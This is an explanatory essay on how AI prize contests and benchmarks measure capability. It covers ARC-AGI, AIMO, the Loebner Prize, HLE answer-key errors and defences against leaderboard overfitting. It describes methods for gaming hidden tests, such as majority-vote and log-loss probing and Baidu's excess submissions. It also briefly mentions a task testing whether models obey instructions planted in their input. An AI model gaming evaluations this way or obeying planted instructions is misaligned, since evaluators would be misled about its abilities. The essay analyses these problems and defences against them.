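# Prize competitions as measures of frontier AI capability

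## What is an AI prize competition, and what does its score estimate?

An AI prize competition is a contest with published rules that pays for the best score, or for reaching a set score, on a defined task. Entrants build a system, usually around a machine-learning model. The organiser tests it on questions the entrants have not seen and ranks the results. Two well-known examples are the ARC Prize, which offered $2 million in 2026 for software that solves abstract puzzles and games, and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which pays for software that solves competition mathematics.

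Such contests supply much of the public evidence about what AI systems can do, and the leading AI companies use the same tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported results on the ARC Prize's puzzles in documents about their 2025 models, according to the organisers' report on that year's contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). However, the organisers have aims besides measurement. ARC Prize's three stated goals for the 2026 contest, which do not include measuring AI, are to get more researchers exploring new ideas, to open-source progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to accelerate the discovery of AGI.

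### Hidden tests, harnesses and Kaggle's two leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score, with or without prize money. A system can do well on any published task by storing the answer, so most serious benchmarks also have a held-out set, meaning test items that the organiser keeps from entrants to check whether a system generalises. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a program the foundation released that scores 100% on all 25 of the benchmark's public games just by replaying human players' moves.

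A language model takes in text or images and returns text, so testing one on a game or a long problem also requires a harness, the software that gives the model the task, tools and memory and collects its answers. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on one model in two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and the other preserved its reasoning between turns. The model's best scores in the two harnesses were 37 points apart.

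Many AI contests, including the ARC Prize and AIMO, run on Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns. Kaggle keeps two rankings, both based on hidden test items. The public leaderboard is visible throughout the contest. A team submits its code, Kaggle runs it on the hidden items, and the team sees only a score, after which it can change the code and try again. The private leaderboard uses different items, and Kaggle reveals it when the contest closes. Prizes normally follow the private leaderboard because no team could tune its entry against it.

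The public and private leaderboards can give different impressions of the same entry. In AIMO's second contest, the eventual winners could not raise their public score in the final days and were disheartened, but they finished first on the private leaderboard with 34 of 50 problems, according to *Math Test?*, an account by NVIDIA, the team's employer. Reported scores also do not always come from the final ranking. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports public-leaderboard scores of 87.22 and 75.56 for entries in the two ARC Prize 2026 tracks.

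### The common task method

This format is about two decades older than Kaggle and grew out of a funding crisis. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American machine translation research for the government. He thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit" and that researchers were admired for elegant theories of language while their systems translated badly. Funding almost disappeared and took decades to return.

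In the late 1980s, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set several teams the same translation task. As referee, the government's standards institute, NIST, produced the test data, kept it secret and supervised the scoring. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task method. It requires public training examples, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee who runs each entry on secret data and reports the score automatically. DARPA later used versions of it for speaker identification, fingerprint matching, information retrieval and reading printed text.

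The method answered Pierce's complaint because researchers now got credit for a theory only if it lowered the error rate. In Liberman's summary of the experience, errors fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data, and most of the progress comes from many small improvements. The method does not establish that a winning system is useful for anything else. Netflix, for example, paid $1 million for the best predictions of its customers' film ratings but never deployed the full winning system.

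In the DARPA evaluations, competitors trained their systems largely on data that the organiser supplied, so the organiser knew what they had been trained on. Most entrants now start from a large model that someone else has trained on a great deal of internet text, and the organiser has no control over what that text includes.

### Three ways to run the test

In the ARC Prize and AIMO, entrants hand over code and the organiser runs it without an internet connection, so the code cannot send out the hidden items. This also lets the organiser give every entry the same computing resources. The ARC-AGI-2 system that Frieder describes, for example, had four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and twelve hours. Commercial models such as GPT and Claude cannot take part because they run only on their developers' computers, so entrants have to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

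A standing leaderboard has no closing date. The best-known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives replies from two models whose names the site conceals, and votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

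P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Commercial models can appear on the site, and new models can join at any time. But there is no answer key, so the rating summarises which answers visitors preferred on the questions they chose to ask. Critics have also objected to how some developers used the site.

The third arrangement is a one-off test on new problems. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians had already solved each problem with a proof of at most 12 pages that they had not made public. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, with no human help. About thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The top system, a harness called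 ProofCouncil that uses several commercial models, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and the only system with an open-weight model solved none.

Fresh problems are about the best protection against a system having seen the answers. But they take a lot of expert time to produce, so there are few of them, and a single problem moves the result by ten percentage points. First Proof also publishes the problems with the results, so it cannot reuse them as a hidden test.

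### ARC-AGI: puzzles and games

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by a rule, which might be as simple as "reflect the shape" or combine several steps. The solver then gets a new input grid and must draw the matching output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has two attempts at each test input, and an answer counts only if every cell is right, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed. Each task has its own rule, and none requires language or specialised knowledge.

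ARC-AGI-1 is the original collection. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues divide it into public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The semi-private tasks supply the intermediate scores during a contest, and the private tasks decide the final result. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but they may have leaked because the foundation has sent them to commercial models for testing.

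The first Kaggle contest on the ARC puzzles, in 2020, had a $20,000 prize pool and 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best private score on ARC-AGI-1 was 53.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning score was 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026.

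ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the contest. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

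Finishing a game is not enough for a high score, because the scoring rule also counts moves. For each level the foundation divides the human baseline, h, by the number of moves the AI took, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 moves and an AI takes 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. Reasoning and calculation between moves don't count. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%, for the game.

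An AI can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a ceiling of 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which allows about 132%. A separate cap prevents this bonus from making up for levels the AI did not complete.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that, for each game, some ordinary people can finish it at first sight, but a typical person would not necessarily finish them all. The baseline h is a middling result among the people who completed a level, so it leaves out those who gave up.

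### AIMO: fifty problems with numerical answers

AIMO takes its name from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days and experts mark their written proofs. Every AIMO problem has a whole number as its answer, between 0 and 999 in the first two contests, and a computer rather than an expert checks it. With so many possible answers, a lucky guess is unlikely, but a right answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

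The first contest, in 2024, used problems below olympiad difficulty. *02 Data Understanding*, one entrant's notes, lists 110 problems, all in plain text with mathematical notation and no diagrams. Ten were public examples, and each of the two leaderboards had 50 hidden problems. Under the rules in AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, the private leaderboard determined how the top five teams shared $253,952. The rest of the $1.048 million pool was for the first team to get at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards. To be paid, a team had to publish its code, methods, data and model parameters.

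### What the winning score estimates

It helps to write down what a contest of this sort computes. Let E be the set of teams that entered and n the number of hidden items, and let x_ij be 1 if team i's entry solves item j and 0 if it does not. Then

winning score = the largest value, over all teams i in E, of (x_i1 + x_i2 + … + x_in) / n.

The items are a sample of a larger class of tasks. The set E contains only teams that wanted to enter and could accept the conditions, and each entry had to fit within the organiser's limits. The published figure is the best result among the entries and may be far from the typical one. A prize score therefore estimates what a self-selected group achieved under stated limits of time, compute and disclosure, and does not directly measure what AI can do.

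The difference was large in the 2025 ARC Prize. Of the 1,455 teams, the winner scored 24.03% on the private tasks, at a computing cost of about 20 cents per task, and the fifth-place team scored 6.53%. In the last quarter of that year, the foundation also tested a system from the company Poetiq, which had built a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per task, while Gemini without the harness scored 31% at 81 cents per task. The contest used different hidden tasks, so the gap is approximate, but the contest result understated what AI could do in late 2025 by a factor of about two. Gemini was not in E because contest entries run without internet access and Google does not release the model's parameters.

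Disclosure rules further limit who enters. ARC Prize requires teams to open-source their solutions before they receive an official private score, so a team that wants to keep a better method secret has good reason not to enter. For these reasons, a contest score will often underestimate the best that anyone could do on the task. It can also overestimate how well the winning entry would do on new items, because the winner may have tuned its entry to the hidden test through repeated submissions or been lucky with the items drawn.

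## How do prizes decide which capability evidence exists?

AI systems can do many things that no prize has tested. A capability ends up as a prize score only if an organiser finds a cheap way to grade it, someone pays for the contest, capable people think it worth entering, and someone publishes the result. Failures are published much less often. Each step removes some evidence, so what remains is far from a random sample of what AI can and cannot do.

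The need for grading probably excludes the most capability evidence. A computer can check AIMO's whole numbers and ARC's grids with almost no effort, so Kaggle could score 15,154 entries to the 2025 ARC Prize, but First Proof needed about thirty experts to grade ten problems. Even very broad tests tend to keep to questions with short, checkable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers mathematics, the sciences and the humanities but excludes open-ended questions. An AI's HLE score therefore doesn't measure how well it chooses research topics.

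Good questions are also expensive. *EternalMath* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark with automatically generated problems, points out that HLE took nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions and a prize pool of $500,000. That is $200 for each question in the final set, before the organisers' costs. A contest needs a funder who wants the answer enough to pay for it, and funders want different things. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for one to find the computer that could best pass for a person.

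The report on the 2025 ARC Prize lists the scores of only five of the 1,455 teams. Knowing that fifty teams had tried some method without success would be useful, but contests rarely pay anyone to write up failures.

### The Loebner Prize

Loebner's contest was an early example of how badly these conditions can distort the evidence. It was based on the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer should count as intelligent if a judge, exchanging written messages with it on any subject, could not tell it from a person. Loebner promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test and a smaller prize every year for the best entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. One of its referees, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, became its best-known critic and gave his account in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

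The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass, so it made the test easier. Each program had to discuss only one topic, which its author chose, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee used a newspaper job advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked the point in the ranking where the humans seemed to begin.

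Joseph Weintraub won the $1,500 prize with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, a trick from the 1965 program ELIZA. Because the topic was whimsical, judges could hardly mark the program down for talking nonsense. Five of the ten judges classed it as human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one because she seemed to know too much. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules did not allow.

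One newspaper's headline was "Computer fools half of human panel", but Robert Epstein, who had organised the contest, concluded that the field had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber rejected both readings, arguing that the programs had fooled people mainly because of the rules, and that the contest could not show what the field had achieved because most of its researchers had stayed away. Nearly all the entrants were amateurs. Researchers who worked on language knew how hard the full problem was, and trying to win the prize would have taken time from their research.

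Shieber explained the problem with an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so the next year's entrants all build bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will eventually matter but won't get anyone higher by next year. Shieber thought a technology prize made sense only if it had a clear purpose and the task lay just beyond what was already possible. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight met both conditions when it began in 1959, because the basic science was known. He wrote that tests of intelligent behaviour were "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals." At the 1992 Loebner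 Prize, the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy.

In his 1994 reply, Loebner defended the contest as a tool for measuring the state of the art in AI, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). This defence is weak because the people doing the most advanced work had not entered. The organisers later dropped the limits on topic, which dealt with one of Shieber's complaints. Even so, *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner posed as a teenage castaway using the internet to ask for rescue. Such a character excuses odd replies much as whimsy does.

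Shieber's either-or now looks too strong. The ARC puzzles were too hard for the programs of 2020 but not hopelessly so, and scores rose over several years as methods improved. He was right, though, that prizes encourage shortcuts, and the brute-force search that won the first ARC contest was arguably one.

### Paying for failures

Most contests reward success, so they produce little evidence about what AI does badly. The Inverse Scaling Prize tried to correct this. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones on almost any task. In 2022 a group of researchers, many of them at New York University and the research organisation FAR AI, offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions with answers, an argument for why the failure mattered, and results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then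 ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check whether the failure was specific to GPT-3 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

The organisers also had to guard against tasks that won because their answer keys were wrong. Better models score worse against a wrong key, so swapping "true" and "false" in an easy quiz would almost certainly produce the effect. The organisers therefore hired people to answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, and these people agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

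The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model has to write a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models were more likely to complete the original quotation instead. Another, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of...?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models answer at random, while larger ones have learned that a beagle is a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they choose the wrong answer with high confidence.

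Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the $20,000 second prizes, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in real use. The organisers therefore paid out about $55,000 of the $250,000. The 11 winning entries also don't show how common such failures are, since the entrants had gone looking for them.

Some of the trends did not hold for larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that resembles the real one, like answering the beagle question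 without the "not", and that only larger models can ignore it. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

A recovery in the trend did not necessarily mean that the larger model was good at the task. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest, and sometimes its best result was close to guessing. One worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on the four remaining tasks. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in which models first improved with size and then got worse, on a task that tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in its input. The prize showed that particular models failed at particular tasks, but it provided much weaker evidence about whether the next generation would.

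### Paying for questions

HLE also paid people to write questions that models would fail. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Before human experts reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The models used as the filter were therefore bound to score badly on the finished test, so their low first scores reflect how the questions were selected as much as how capable the models were.

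The filter has a less obvious effect as well. It lets through questions that are too hard for the models, but also questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. Let w be the share of all submitted questions that have a wrong key and p the share that get past the models. If the models never happen to match a wrong key, every such question gets through, and

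share of wrong keys after the filter = w / p.

About 13,000 of roughly 70,000 attempts reached the reviewers, so p was about 19%. If 5% of the submitted questions had a wrong key, about 27% of those that reached the reviewers would have one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows w, the true share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and some attempts may have been second tries at the same question. Even so, a filter of this kind can multiply a small error rate by about five.

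The reviewers then had to catch the errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research, and it blamed the way the benchmark had rewarded contributors. In a later check by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The Inverse Scaling organisers had an easier job because almost anyone could check their answers, such as that a beagle is a dog.

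A larger audit came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. The audits used different standards, so it is hard to give a single error rate. But if 15% of the official answers were wrong, an AI that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

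The errors affected the level of the scores more than the order. Zhai and colleagues report results for seven models before and after the corrections, using the questions without images:

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
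| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every model gained between about 8 and 12 points, and the ranking stayed the same apart from one broken tie. On the questions where the problem or the answer had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the auditors used the answers of leading models to help find and repair errors. Human experts made the final decisions, but this process could have pulled some of the corrected answers towards those that models tend to give. Still, HLE in early 2026 was much less misleading about which model was ahead than about how far AI was from expert knowledge.

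### Paying for ideas

As an alternative to the Loebner Prize, Shieber proposed that a committee reward discoveries for their originality and importance, even if they gave no advantage in a contest. The committee would make no award in a year without a good enough discovery. ARC Prize similarly rewards papers alongside its score contest, but it makes these awards every year. In 2025 the best paper won $50,000, twice the prize for the highest score, and the number of papers rose to 90 from 47 the year before.

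The winning paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest PaLM model had 540 billion. The network starts with a rough answer to a puzzle and some working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

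CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, won third prize with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and trains it on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the grids. The idea is that a short description has to use the rule behind the puzzle, so it should also produce the missing grid. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. CompressARC scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

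A contest that paid only for scores would have had little reason to reward either result. CompressARC scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, less than the fifth-placed team, so it would probably have won nothing. Yet it is evidence that a program can solve a fair share of the original ARC puzzles without having learned from any other data, which the leaderboard could not show. The papers also contributed to the leaderboard results. According to ARC Prize (2025), the winning entry combined a larger model with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Paper awards do depend on the judges' taste. ARC Prize believes that AGI still needs new ideas, so it is not surprising that it honoured small, unusual systems.

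### Do shared benchmarks narrow research?

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson think that benchmarks have narrowed the whole field of AI. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), they use interviews and computational analysis to trace AI research from the 1950s onwards. Researchers at first explored freely and judged one another's work by peer review and theoretical argument. After the funding cuts of the 1980s, the American government pushed the field towards measurable progress on set tasks, the same change that produced the common task method. Koch and Peterson grant that this had many benefits, such as making progress visible and helping the field absorb new people quickly. But it also discouraged work that would not soon raise a score. In their view, it left AI with an "epistemic monoculture" of ever-larger deep learning models, which has held back progress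 on explainability and on reducing ethical and environmental harms.

Shieber had noticed the same tendency on a smaller scale. At the Message Understanding Conferences, a yearly DARPA-sponsored test of language systems, entrants were turning to simpler methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates, because these suited the test. Neither account shows how AI would have developed without benchmarks. Deep learning may have taken over mainly because it worked better than the alternatives, and researchers might have converged on it anyway.

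The usual reply is that a shared target makes results comparable. Phan and colleagues argue that HLE gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing what AI can do. The ARC puzzles came to serve the same purpose in 2025, once four leading developers were reporting ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, the documents published about a new model. ARC Prize could compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Nobody could have made that comparison if each company had reported only its own reasoning test. The drawback is that all four companies then had a reason to get better at the same coloured-grid puzzles.

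Prizes can soften this trade-off but probably cannot avoid it. ARC's paper awards brought in a wider range of methods, though all of them still addressed the same puzzles. The Inverse Scaling Prize let entrants choose their own tasks and got 11 quite different ones, from rounding numbers to judging bets, but a model's combined score on them would not mean much.

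## How can entrants overfit a test they never see?

An entrant can overfit a hidden test without seeing any of its questions, because every score reveals some information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a program gets 70 right. The entrant changes the answer to question 1 and submits again. The score rises to 71 if the new answer is right and falls to 69 if the old one was. After repeating this for every question, the entrant can submit a perfect entry, although the program is no better than before.

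Honest teams can also overfit, though more mildly. A team tries two settings, keeps the one with the higher score, builds on it and repeats. Some of the gains are real and others come from quirks of the test questions, but the team cannot tell which is which. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, because the team adapts each submission to the scores of earlier ones.

### A good score from random answers

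Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject at all. On a test with n yes-or-no questions, the attacker does the following:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets that remain, and submit the result.

A set of random answers to n questions scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or about 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 questions. The sets kept in step 2 beat chance on these particular questions by about 0.4/√n on average, or 0.6 points, so each is like a voter who is right 50.6% of the time.

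One such voter is nearly useless, but many together are not. With m voters, the right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to m, while the random scatter in the vote grows only in proportion to √m. The lead relative to the scatter therefore grows like √m × 1/√n. Since m is about half of k, the false gain grows like √(k/n). A normal approximation, which is reasonable while k is well below n, gives

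false gain ≈ 0.23 × √(k/n).

With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the gain is about 11 points, so an entry made from random answers would score about 61%. The luckiest of the 1,000 random sets would score only about 52.6% alone, so most of the gain comes from combining the information in the scores. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public and 8,000 private answers. The public score became more inflated as submissions increased, while the private score stayed near 50%.

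Kaggle rounded its scores to about five decimal places, which does not prevent the attack. The attack works as long as the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. With five decimals, that includes any test with fewer than ten billion items. Limiting k, the number of submissions, is more effective.

### How much the theory guarantees

The risk is much smaller if an entrant prepares all k submissions before seeing any score. Call the share of the whole class of tasks that an entry would solve its true ability. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one entry's score on n randomly drawn items exceeds its true ability by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of k entries is at most k times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

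ε = √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no entry's score is too high by more than ε. The number of submissions, k, affects ε only through a logarithm, so it has little effect. With δ = 0.05, raising k from a thousand to a million increases ε by about 30%, whereas √(k/n) becomes about 32 times as large.

The number of items matters much more, and prize contests have few. The 2025 ARC Prize received 15,154 entries, and its live ranking used 120 tasks. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 23 points, almost as large as the winner's final score of 24%. That margin assumes that no team changed its entries in response to a score. Teams did, so the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), which here is about 11, or 1,100 points on a 100-point scale. Statistical theory alone therefore could not rule out large errors in the scores, though the scores may still have been accurate.

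Far fewer submissions counted towards the final ranking on the private tasks. If each of the 1,455 teams had one final entry, the formula gives a margin of 21 points, which is hardly better than 23. The larger benefit is that no team could use a private score to design its next entry, which rules out attacks like the majority vote. If someone picks a single entry without looking at the private results, k is 1 and the margin falls to 11 points. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, so the typical random error is smaller than these margins.

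### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

The private set protects the final result but does nothing for the ranking that everyone watches during the contest. Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, changes what the public leaderboard reports. The organiser chooses a margin η and compares each new score with the entrant's best reported score so far:

- If the new score is better by more than η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
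- Otherwise, report the old best score again.

An entrant who changes one answer now learns nothing, because the score has moved by only 1/n. The proof relies on counting. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the reported score can improve by η only about 1/η times. A short list of when it improved, and to what value, is enough to reconstruct everything the entrant learned. There are relatively few such lists, so there are relatively few entries that the entrant could have ended up submitting, and the bound for submissions fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. A wide margin reveals less but makes the scores coarser. With the best choice of η, the error in the reported best score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

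( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln k / n). Hardt narrowed the gap in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) with a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

Choosing η before a contest is hard, so Blum and Hardt designed a version of the Ladder that sets the margin itself. It measures how much the new and old entries differ from item to item and requires an improvement of about one standard error. They reran a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, except that a few neighbouring teams in the top ten swapped places. The rerun showed that the method does little harm, but not that it was necessary, because that contest had little overfitting.

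The Ladder works much less well on small tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that beat it on simulated medical-style data. The leaderboard used about 40 cases, each with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submits 1,000 models that each use one measurement and notes the last one that improved the reported score. The attacker then keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others, and repeats. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, when the expected error on fresh data was about 1. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggested obscuring the exact score by averaging it over random resamples of the leaderboard data. An ordinary limit on submissions would also stop this attack.

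Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues developed another defence, the reusable holdout, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a model is, and the method computes the answer on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, which is used to publish statistics without exposing any one person's record. An entrant can't easily use a score to learn the answer to a hidden item if the score barely depends on any single item.

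According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), noise of this kind reduces the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to about k^(1/4)/√n. With 10,000 submissions and 40,000 items, and ignoring constants, the error falls from 50 points to 5. With the ARC Prize's 15,154 entries and 120 tasks, however, the error with noise is still about 100 points, and the Ladder's is about 49. Neither defence guarantees much with so few items. Feldman and colleagues noted that most contests and benchmarks still used a plain hidden test.

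### A perfect score without a classifier

Some scoring rules reveal much more about the test answers than a percentage score does. Many Kaggle contests ask for probabilities and use log loss, which penalises an entry more the less probability it gave to the true answer. If an entrant gives "yes" a probability of p on a yes-or-no item, the loss is −ln(1 − p) when the answer is no. When the answer is yes, the loss is lower by L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which the entrant sets by choosing p.

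Suppose the entrant sets L to 1, 2 and 4 for three items and gives every other item a probability of one half, so that the loss on those other items is the same whichever answer is right. The total loss falls by a whole number between 0 and 7, and each number corresponds to exactly one combination of answers. A fall of 5, for example, means yes, no, yes. One submission therefore reveals three answers, and the entrant can move on to the next three. The precision of the numbers limits how many answers a single submission can reveal.

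Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this method in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening. He reached a perfect loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a program to do the task. He concluded that organisers should judge contestants only on data that was not used to calculate the scores they had already seen.

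### Baidu and ImageNet

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers allowed two submissions a week to the test server. In June, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 47. The team made more than 40 of them in five days. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

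ImageNet's organisers said the extra submissions mattered because they let Baidu's team choose the luckiest of many very similar systems and use the test data to decide what to work on next. The organisers asked Baidu not to enter for the next 12 months. The team apologised and called the breach a mistake, and Baidu later dismissed the scientist responsible, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

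By a rough calculation, the extra submissions might have accounted for much of Baidu's 0.22-percentage-point lead over Google. On a test of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, so the luckiest of 200 equally good and unrelated systems would appear about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's entries were probably closely related, which would reduce the benefit of picking the luckiest one, but Baidu could also have gained by using the test results to choose research directions. The extra submissions could hardly have affected the broader finding that error rates had fallen to about 5%.

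### Overfitting in real contests

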